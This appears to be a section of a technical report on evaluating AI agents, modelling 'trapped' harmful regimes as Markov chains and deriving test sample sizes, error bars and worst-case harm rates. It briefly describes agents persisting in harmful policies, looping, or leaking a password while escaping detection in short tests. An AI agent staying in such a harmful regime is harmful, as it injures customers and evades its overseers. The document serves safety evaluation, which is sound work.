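### Where strict closure can come from

Text-generation software often excludes some tokens from consideration at each step. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, top-*k* sampling samples from the *k* most probable, and nucleus sampling samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. Welleck and colleagues prove that all three can make a model write forever. They construct a network that always ranks the end-of-text token last but keeps its probability above a fixed level. Sampling from all tokens eventually ends the text, but a method that always excludes the lowest-ranked token never does. Their remedy is to keep the end-of-text token among the candidates at every step. A developer could similarly make sure that an agent can always hand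 its work over to a person.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a trap that greedy decoding creates and ordinary sampling does not. A model has to get from a start node to a goal through a junction with five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the path continues through the correct exit 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the exits apart gives each one 14%, so returning to the start, at 30%, is the most probable single choice. If the model considers only its current position, greedy decoding sends it back every time, and the start and the junction form a closed class. With ordinary sampling, the same model takes one of the exits on 70% of its visits to the junction.

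The trained model also had access to its earlier path, and some of its greedy attempts escaped. But many ran out of tokens, and only about 5% reached the goal.

Real reasoning models got into similar loops when working on problems from a school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model it learned from. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. These were loops in reasoning text rather than harmful patterns in an agent's work, but developers have to choose a decoding method for agents too.

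Irreversible effects can make a trap impossible for an agent to escape under any decoding method. If an agent leaks a password and outsiders keep using it, the harm continues whatever the agent does, until somebody changes the password. Many irreversible steps, such as sending a wrong payment, don't trap the agent, because it may work normally afterwards.

An agent with a growing memory may also stay trapped forever even though it always has some chance of leaving. In a finite chain, the positive transition probabilities have a smallest value, so a run that keeps getting chances to leave eventually does. But if an agent adds notes without limit, its chance of leaving may shrink every day. For example, if the chance on day *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², it is never zero, but half of all runs never leave.

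Text loops seem to become harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues observed that the longer a model repeats itself, the higher the probability it assigns to continuing. In the junction puzzle, they made one training example in a thousand an endless loop, which was enough to push the model's probability of returning to the start towards 1 as a loop went on.

### The example with exits

Suppose runs in the four-state example can return to F, with probability *d* per day from N and *e* per day from T. F, N and T then form a single closed class, so every run has the same long-run harm rate.

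As with resets, the rate is the expected number of harms between two returns to F, divided by the expected number of days. After ten days in F on average, a run enters N with probability 0.9 and stays for 1/*d* days on average, or enters T with probability 0.1 and stays for 1/*e* days on average. The rate is therefore

(0.9 × 0.001/*d* + 0.1 × 0.2/*e*) / (10 + 0.9/*d* + 0.1/*e*)

- For *d* = *e* = 0.001, this is 20.9/1,010, or about 0.0207.
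- For *d* = 0.0001 and *e* = 0.001, it is 29/9,110, or about 0.0032.
- For *d* = 0.001 and *e* = 0.0001, it is 200.9/1,910, or about 0.105.

The following table compares these rates with the expected harm rates of a fresh run over shorter periods.

| Exits | First 100 days | First 250 days | First 2,500 days | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0188 | 0.0201 | 0.0208 | 0.0209 |
| *d* = *e* = 0.001 | 0.0186 | 0.0199 | 0.0206 | 0.0207 |
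| *d* = 0.0001, *e* = 0.001 | 0.0181 | 0.0183 | 0.0101 | 0.0032 |
| *d* = 0.001, *e* = 0.0001 | 0.0193 | 0.0217 | 0.0377 | 0.105 |

The long-run rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of 33, but the two agents are hard to tell apart in a 100-day test. Their transition probabilities differ by at most 0.0009 on any day, so if the same random numbers drove both agents, they would behave identically for all 100 days with probability at least 91%. An evaluator who counted only harms would need about 9,000 runs of each agent for even a modest chance of detecting the difference.

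### Nearly closed classes

Without exits, the example has two eigenvalues equal to 1, because the difference between N and T lasts forever. With exits, one of them drops to 0.999, 0.9991 and 0.9998 in the three versions, so the difference fades slowly. The relaxation time is how long a difference between starting points takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. It equals 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue below 1, and is 1,000 days in the first version, about 1,100 in the second and about 5,300 in the third.

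A chain with only two states, N and T, gives nearly the same numbers. A run leaves N with probability *d* per day, and its next regime is then T with probability 0.1, so its daily probability of switching from N to T is about 0.1*d*. Its daily probability of switching back is about 0.9*e*. The gap 1 − λ is roughly the sum of these two probabilities. In the second version, the sum is 0.00001 + 0.0009 = 0.00091, which gives the relaxation time of about 1,100 days.

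The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando developed the theory behind this shortcut. It applies to nearly completely decomposable chains, which *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) describes as separate Markov chains linked by transitions with very low probability. According to *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019), Simon and Ando proved that each group of states first settles into its own local equilibrium, almost as if the links did not exist. Probability then moves between the groups much more slowly, and in this phase an analyst can treat each group as a single state. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* cites later numerical work, including Courtois's from 1977, as evidence that this approximation is quite robust when the two time scales are far apart.

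The local equilibrium inside a leaky trap is called a quasi-stationary distribution. It is the long-run distribution over the trap's states among runs that have not yet left. Once a run has settled into this distribution, the run's chance of leaving is the same every day, so a single number, *e*, can describe the exit from T. For example, suppose that in the long run one day in four in T is active and the rest are quiet, and that on 0.4% of active days somebody notices the trouble and returns the agent to F. Then *e* is about 0.001.

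A run that has just entered a trap may have a very different chance of leaving from one that has been stuck for longer. Suppose the chance is 5% per day for the first ten days and 0.01% per day after that. About 40% of trapped runs leave within ten days, and the others stay for another 10,000 days on average. An evaluator who watched only the first ten days would estimate an average escape time of 20 days. If agents' habits strengthen the way text loops do, early recoveries will make traps look much easier to leave than they are.

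The method of Xu and Aggarwal counts the difference between N and T as transient, however slow the exits are, because the peripheral subspace includes only eigenvalues of size exactly one. With *d* = *e* = 0.001, the persistent profile is 0.0207 for every state. With N as the anchor, the transient part for T is about 199 harms. Mathematically, this is a start-up effect, but for a customer with a trapped agent it may last the whole contract.

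### Why the gain can jump

As *d* and *e* shrink towards zero, the chain approaches the original one without exits, but its long-run rate may not approach the original gain. For very small values, the rate is approximately

(0.0009 + 0.02 × *d*/*e*) / (0.9 + 0.1 × *d*/*e*)

The long-run rate depends only on the ratio of the two exit probabilities. It is 0.0209 if they are equal, close to 0.001 if *d* is much smaller than *e*, and close to 0.2 if *d* is much larger. A chain can therefore be arbitrarily close to the original and still have any long-run rate between 0.001 and 0.2.

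Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, give a three-state example in which the long-run shares of time also depend on the ratio of two small probabilities. But they prove that if a run moves easily among the states of a group, a small change to the chain hardly affects how the run divides its time within the group, even if it completely changes the total time spent in the group. The harm rates inside N and T are therefore much safer to carry over from one version of an agent to the next than the share of time spent in each.

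The expected harm over a fixed number of days has no such jumps, because it is a sum of products of transition probabilities and so changes smoothly with them. A jump can occur only in the long-run limit, where it matters whether a rare transition is possible at all, as in Wang and Atia's minimal example.

Lee and Ryu (2026) show that the long-run average is continuous among policies that give every action some probability. It can jump only where an action's probability reaches zero, as in Schweitzer's 1968 counterexample.

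Even without a jump, the long-run rate can be extremely sensitive to small changes. In *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014) consider a small increase in the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, with an equal decrease in the probability of staying in *i*. For small changes, the largest relative change in any state's long-run share of time is, to within a factor of two, the increase divided by the probability that a run from *i* reaches *j* before returning to *i*.

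With *d* = *e* = 0.001, the divisor is 0.001 for the move from T to F and 0.09 for the move from F to N. A small change in how agents leave the trap therefore has about ninety times the effect of an equal change in how fresh agents enter the normal regime.

A model update or a new prompt can thus greatly change the long-run rate while barely changing everyday behaviour. Suppose new instructions make trapped agents only a tenth as likely to drop a harmful policy on a given day, so *e* falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 while *d* stays at 0.001. The long-run rate rises from 0.0207 to 0.105, but the rate over the first 250 days rises only from 0.0199 to 0.0217.

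An update that makes an action impossible can make a trap permanent. For example, a developer might protect an agent's memory from tampering by stopping the agent from editing it. If deleting a bad note was the only way out of T, the agent can no longer leave. Switching from full sampling to greedy decoding could have the same effect.

### Comparing escape time with deployment length

For most reports, how a trap's escape time compares with the length of the deployment matters more than whether the trap is strictly closed. The escape time is the average time a run stays in the trap, and the deployment lasts until somebody retires or resets the agent. If the escape time is longer than the deployment, the report should treat the trap as a closed class, with a separate harm rate and the probability that a run gets stuck in it.

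The table shows how well this works for a run that is in T at the start of a 250-day deployment.

| Escape time | Chance of no escape in 250 days | Average share of the 250 days before the first escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 days | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 days | 78% | 89% |
| 250 days | 37% | 63% |
| 25 days | under 0.01% | 10% |

When escaping a trap takes about as long as the deployment lasts, treating the trap as permanent overstates the time before the first escape by more than half, so the report should also give the escape rate. Whether a trap is effectively permanent can differ between customers of the same agent, because their deployments differ in length. The vending-machine agent that recovered after more than 800 messages would have been trapped for all of a 500-message deployment, but only delayed in a 10,000-message one.

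The normal regime needs the same comparison, because every return from N to F gives an agent another chance to get trapped. In the version with *d* = 0.001 and *e* = 0.0001, a run stays in T for 10,000 days on average but in N for only 1,000, so only T seems safe to treat as closed for a deployment of 2,500 days. Treating both as closed would give a harm rate of 0.0208 over that period, when the true rate is 0.0377.

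A single long-run rate is a good forecast only when the deployment lasts many times longer than the relaxation time. In the version with a long-run rate of 0.0032, the relaxation time is more than four working years. After ten working years, the expected average harm rate of a fresh run is still about three times the long-run rate.

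## What a finite test can show about traps

An evaluator has to find a trap before comparing its escape time with the length of a deployment, and every test has a limited number of runs of limited length. The number of runs mostly determines which regimes the test finds, and the length of the runs determines how well it measures each regime.

### One long run or many short ones

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 agent-days for testing from the fresh start, F. A single 5,000-day run has a 0.9 probability of ending up in the normal regime, N. If it does, it provides no data about the trapped regime, T, however long it continues. Xu and Aggarwal add that logs of many runs have the same limitation if they never cover some branch of the chain.

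Very short runs have the opposite problem, because they may end before the agent has settled. By step 5, only about 4% of runs from F have entered T, and about half of those have not yet caused a harm. The table compares four ways to use the same 5,000 days.

| Test | Chance that no run enters T | Expected harm rate (the gain is 0.0209) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 5,000 days | 90% | 0.0209 |
| 20 runs of 250 days | 12% | 0.0201 |
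| 100 runs of 50 days | under 0.01% | 0.0167 |
| 1,000 runs of 5 days | under 0.01% | 0.0038 |

A hundred runs of 50 days look like a good compromise only because runs leave F after ten days on average. If they stayed there for 1,000 days on average, with the same nine-to-one odds, there would be a 61% chance that all 100 runs miss T. An evaluator who doesn't know how long agents take to settle can start many runs of moderate length and extend a random sample of them. If new patterns keep appearing in the extended runs, the runs that weren't extended were too short.

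### A trap that never appears

Twenty long runs all miss T with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An evaluator who sees no trap in 20 runs therefore needs to know how common a trap could still be. If each run has probability *p* of showing the trap, *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. For 20 runs the limit is 15%, so a clean result is quite compatible with the true figure of 10%.

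*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A tester needs 299 independent trials to have at most a 5% chance of a clean result when the true rate is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. If each trial is a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Sol, at $104 per run, the two tests would cost about $31,000 and $311,000.

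Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester is unsure whether a trap catches 10% of runs or 5%. Twenty clean runs are about a third as likely if the rate is 10% as if it is 5%, so they cut the odds of the higher rate to about a third of what they were. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate by only a tenth. Halving those odds would take 138 clean runs.

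To estimate an upper limit on a fresh agent's daily chance of entering T, the rule of three should be applied only to days spent in F. Suppose 20 fresh runs of 10,000 days each all settle in N. The runs spent only about 200 of those 200,000 days in F, so the limit is 3/200, or 1.5% per day, and the true value is 1%. Dividing 3 by all 200,000 days would give a limit of 0.0015%, which is well below the true value. The days spent in N instead limit the chance of a leak from N into T, to about 0.0015% per day.

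The same calculation gives an upper limit on an agent's daily chance of leaving a trap. If 1,000 fresh agents work for 250 days, about 100 of them spend a total of roughly 24,000 days in T without leaving. Their daily chance of leaving is then probably below 3/24,000, which means an average escape time of more than 8,000 days. This assumes the chance stays the same however long a run has been in the trap. No finite number of days would bring the limit to zero.

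### Error bars that are forty times too small

Now suppose an evaluator follows 50 fresh runs for 10,000 steps each and finds a harm rate of 0.0209. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion treats all 500,000 steps as independent:

√(0.0209 × 0.9791 / 500,000) ≈ 0.0002

But almost all the uncertainty comes from how many of the 50 runs happen to end up in T. The long-run rates of fresh runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0597, so the standard error of their average is

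0.0597 / √50 ≈ 0.0084

This is about 40 times larger. With the smaller figure, the 95% interval extends only 0.0004 on either side of the estimate, but one more trapped run moves the estimate by 0.004. The interval contains the true rate only if exactly five runs are trapped, which happens in fewer than one in five tests.

| Test | Standard error, steps treated as independent | Standard error, allowing for runs | Expected harm rate |
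|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs of 10,000 steps | 0.0002 | 0.0084 | 0.0209 |
| 50 runs of 100,000 steps | 0.00006 | 0.0084 | 0.0209 |
| 500 runs of 1,000 steps | 0.0002 | 0.0027 | 0.0207 |
| 5,000 runs of 100 steps | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0188 |

Making the runs ten times longer shrinks the wrong error bar but leaves the correct one unchanged. Using more runs shrinks the correct error bar. In the last row, though, the runs are so short that the rate is 0.0021 below the gain, more than twice the standard error.

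Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* and Kaur both use. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's work on surveys:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. In the example, each run is a cluster of 10,000 steps and ρ is about 0.17, so the design effect is about 1,740. The 500,000 steps therefore give as much information about the average as 287 independent steps would. Each run gives less information than six independent steps, no matter how long it lasts.

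### Counting runs instead of steps

The remedy is to cluster standard errors by run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster. If observations in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these terms increase the standard error. When all runs have the same length, the result is essentially the standard deviation of the run-level rates divided by the square root of the number of runs.

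Miller's own clusters are groups of related questions. Accounting for clustering tripled the standard error for a real model on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in several languages. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

Some studies of agents already do this. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model 15 tasks with five attempts per task and computed its intervals by resampling whole tasks. Intervals that treated the attempts as independent would have been about 1.5 times narrower. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) resamples whole episodes for the same reason.

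Published safety results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reports that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced any harm, but not the chance that a single response to a user is harmful.

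Sometimes even a single run is too small to count as an independent observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put copies of one model in groups of eight and had them discuss for 30 rounds how to divide a budget. In both scenarios tested, these copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group counts as one observation.

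Much of that shift also appeared when an agent worked alone for the same number of model calls. An average shift also does not measure how alike the members of one group become. The conclusion is still a sensible default, because if 50 agents share a memory, one bad note could trap them all, and the evaluator may have only one independent run.

Clustering also has a limit, because the formula can only use variation that appears in the sample. In the 12% of tests where all 20 runs miss T, the run-level rates are nearly identical, so the clustered error bar is tiny. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for such formulas. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations, found that intervals based on the central limit theorem fail for small clustered samples too, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters does better.

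For a trap, estimating the share of trapped runs directly is simpler. If five of 50 runs are trapped, the exact 95% interval for the share is 3.3% to 21.8%. If the harm rate is 0.2 in the trap and 0.001 outside it, the corresponding interval for the gain is about 0.008 to 0.044.

That calculation requires seeing that there are two groups, which is easiest in a plot of each run's harm rate. With 50 runs of 10,000 steps, about 45 dots would lie near 0.001 and five near 0.2, with none in between. In runs of only 250 days, the groups are still easy to tell apart, because most normal runs have caused no harms and a typical trapped run has caused nearly 50. In runs of 30 days, the groups begin to overlap, because a typical trapped run has caused only about four harms and some have caused none.

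Evaluators should look at this plot before fitting a more elaborate model. HiBayES, a framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, handles evaluation data with several levels, such as repeated attempts within tasks within subject areas. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses related models to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation. Such models commonly assume that the differences between clusters follow a bell curve. That assumption fails when runs split between N and T, because a bell curve would put many runs at intermediate harm rates where there are none.

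### How many samples it takes to find the classes

Xu and Aggarwal give a sample size for recovering the whole class structure. Suppose a tester can start the agent in any of its *n* states and watch one step, as often as necessary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tester finds every possible transition, and therefore every closed class and cycle, after

log(*n*²/δ) / *p*ₘᵢₙ

samples from each state, where *p*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest transition probability above zero and log is the natural logarithm. The reasoning is short. A transition with probability *p* stays unseen in *K* samples with probability at most e^(−*pK*). There are at most *n*² transitions, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *n*² times that, and the formula makes the product equal to δ.

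For four states and 95% confidence, the tester needs about 577 samples per state if the smallest probability is 0.01, as in the example, and about 577,000 if it is 0.00001. The samples needed per state grow only logarithmically with the number of states, but the total still grows with every state added.

The tester doesn't know the smallest transition probability. Xu and Aggarwal point out that a chain with a rare transition and a chain without it can produce the same data, even though their closed classes differ. After 577 samples from T without an exit, the tester can rule out an exit with a daily probability of 0.01 but not one with a daily probability of 0.00001. It makes more sense to use the deployment to decide how small a probability to test for. An exit with a daily probability of 0.004 takes 250 days on average to occur, and the tester needs about 1,440 samples per state to find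 all transitions at least that likely.

Finding the classes does not show how often runs enter them. Xu and Aggarwal's separate bound for absorption probabilities requires about 18,000 complete runs from each transient state to estimate both probabilities in the example to within 0.025. That guarantee covers the worst case. If a tenth of runs enter a trap, an ordinary sample-size calculation gives about 550 runs for the same precision.

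The bound on class structure also assumes that a tester can start the agent anywhere. Yu and Heidt's learning algorithms for chains with several closed classes require data from all relevant states and advance knowledge of which transitions are possible. Testers don't have that data or knowledge for an agent at a customer's site.

Saved snapshots can come close under three conditions:

- The snapshot must contain the agent's full state. *Computation, Not Memory* has a useful check, which is to replay each episode's saved commands from its random seed and confirm that this reproduces every saved state.
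- The outside world must be part of the snapshot too. In practice this means a simulation.
- The same model version must still be available, with fresh randomness for each copy.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers test agents' tools, describes comparisons in which several versions of an agent branch from one recorded state. A tester can use the same method to sample exits from T, but first needs a trapped state, either one an agent has reached or a plausible one built by hand, as Chen did by deleting a rule from an agent's summary. Copies of one snapshot also form a cluster, so if 500 copies of a single trapped agent all stay trapped, the tester learns much more about that agent's memory than about other ways of being in T.

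### Runs that end too early

A looping agent usually appears in the records as a timeout. Suppose agents in N finish their test and agents in T loop until the time limit. An evaluator who drops timeouts as failed measurements removes every trapped run from the data. The measured harm rate then falls from 0.0209 to 0.001, and the measured share of trapped runs falls from 10% to zero.

Keeping timed-out runs and treating them as ordinary runs that ended early is better than discarding them, but it can still mislead. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the steps of such a run up to the cut-off and adds no success or failure at the end. This works if the cut-off is unrelated to what the agent is doing. But a time limit is especially likely to cut off looping agents, and the method would predict their future from agents that were still making progress. An evaluator should give timed-out runs their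 own "stuck" outcome, state the time limit, and continue a random sample of these runs for much longer.

Averaging only the completed escapes tends to underestimate how long agents take to leave a trap. Suppose agents leave with probability 0.001 per day, so the true mean is 1,000 days, and a tester follows 100 trapped runs for 240 days each. About 21 leave, after 115 days on average. The correct estimate of the daily escape probability divides the number of escapes by all the days that runs spent in the trap, including runs that never left. That is 21 escapes in about 21,000 days, or 0.001 per day.

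People also stop harmful runs because of the harm, as Bottleneck Labs did with two of its businesses. If testers stop every run at its first harm, they can still estimate T's harm rate, since a trapped run causes its first harm after five days on average. But they cannot learn whether the agent would have left T by itself.

### When the chain is the wrong model

All these sample sizes assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant. Suppose an analyst records only whether each day brought a harm, and so cannot tell whether a run is in N or T. Among settled fresh runs, the chance of a harm on the day after a harmless day is about 19% if the harmless day followed a day with a harm, and 1.4% if it followed another harmless day. If the daily record were a first-order chain, the two figures would be equal.

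The order test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks for such memory by comparing chains with one and two steps of memory using the Akaike information criterion, which favors a better fit but penalizes each extra parameter. In simulations, the test detected two-step memory in all 15 sets of traces that had it. The paper's other check, on the times to success, detected it in none. A fitted chain can therefore predict when agents succeed but misrepresent the steps they take to get there.

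Dhodapkar and Pishori tested how much history was needed to predict the next risk level in their agents' traces. Using only the current level, they predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A formal test rejected the first-order chain, which uses only the current level. However, a monitor that also used the previous level caught exactly the same share of violations as the first-order monitor, with the same rate of false alarms, so the first-order model was good enough for warnings a few steps ahead.

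We can learn little about traps from that result, because none of the traces was longer than 25 steps. An order test covers only the last few steps, but a bad note may be hundreds of steps old. Adding more past days to the state does not solve the problem either. In the harm-only records, both a harm and a harmless day can follow any history, so a fitted chain with a memory of any fixed length has a single closed class. It would predict one long-run rate for runs that each settle at one of two rates. The analyst has to add the missing information to the state or fit a model with hidden regimes.

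The probabilities can also change during a test. When Zheng and colleagues ran their experiment on DeepSeek, the runs with discussion used the provider's name "deepseek-chat", and those without it used "deepseek-v4-flash". The exact versions behind these names are not on record, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from the model. The model could also change during a test that lasts months, and clustering by run would not reveal this, since an update affects all runs at once. Starting some runs later than others makes it possible to separate the effect of an agent's age from the effect of the date.

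### Worst-case gains

A more cautious approach is to calculate with every chain that the evidence allows. Wang and Atia develop the theory for this. For each state and action, the tester specifies a set of possible transition probabilities. The calculation then uses the worst member of each set to produce a robust gain vector, which gives the worst long-run average for every start. Their version concerns rewards, so the worst average is the lowest one, and applying it to harm means finding the highest rate instead.

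Suppose a tester has followed 50 fresh runs for 10,000 days each, and five were trapped. The tester accepts the class rates of 0.001 and 0.2, and assumes that a run in F has at most a 0.02 chance per day of moving to T. No run started with inherited memory, so the tester allows for the possibility that every run from I ends up in T, but assumes that runs leave I as quickly as they leave F. The 45 normal runs spent about 450,000 days in N without a leak, so the tester takes the daily chance of a leak to be at most 0.0000067.

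| Start | Estimated gain | Worst gain if N and T are closed | Worst gain if N may leak | Worst average over 250 days if N may leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0209 | 0.0408 | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| I | not tested | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.192 |
| N | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0012 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The third column of rates shows how sensitive the method is. If the tester allows for even a tiny leak from N and cannot rule out that T is permanent, the worst case is the leaky agent, with a gain of 0.2 from every start. More data would lower the limit on the leak but leave the gain at 0.2. The tester can lower the gain only with a reason to believe that a transition is impossible or that agents do leave T. For example, if a detector is known to return trapped agents to F with probability at least 0.004 per day, the worst gain drops to about 0.0014 from every start.

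The leak hardly matters over 250 days. The worst average from N is 0.0012, and the worst average from F is about twice the estimate, mostly because the tester has seen only five trapped runs. The figure for I is large because nobody has tested that start.

Wang and Atia also prove that the opponent gains nothing in the long run by changing the probabilities from day to day, even in response to the run's whole history. The worst gain therefore still holds if an update or a changing environment alters the agent's behaviour, but only while the probabilities stay within the tester's sets. The tester must choose those sets, because the theory does not specify them.
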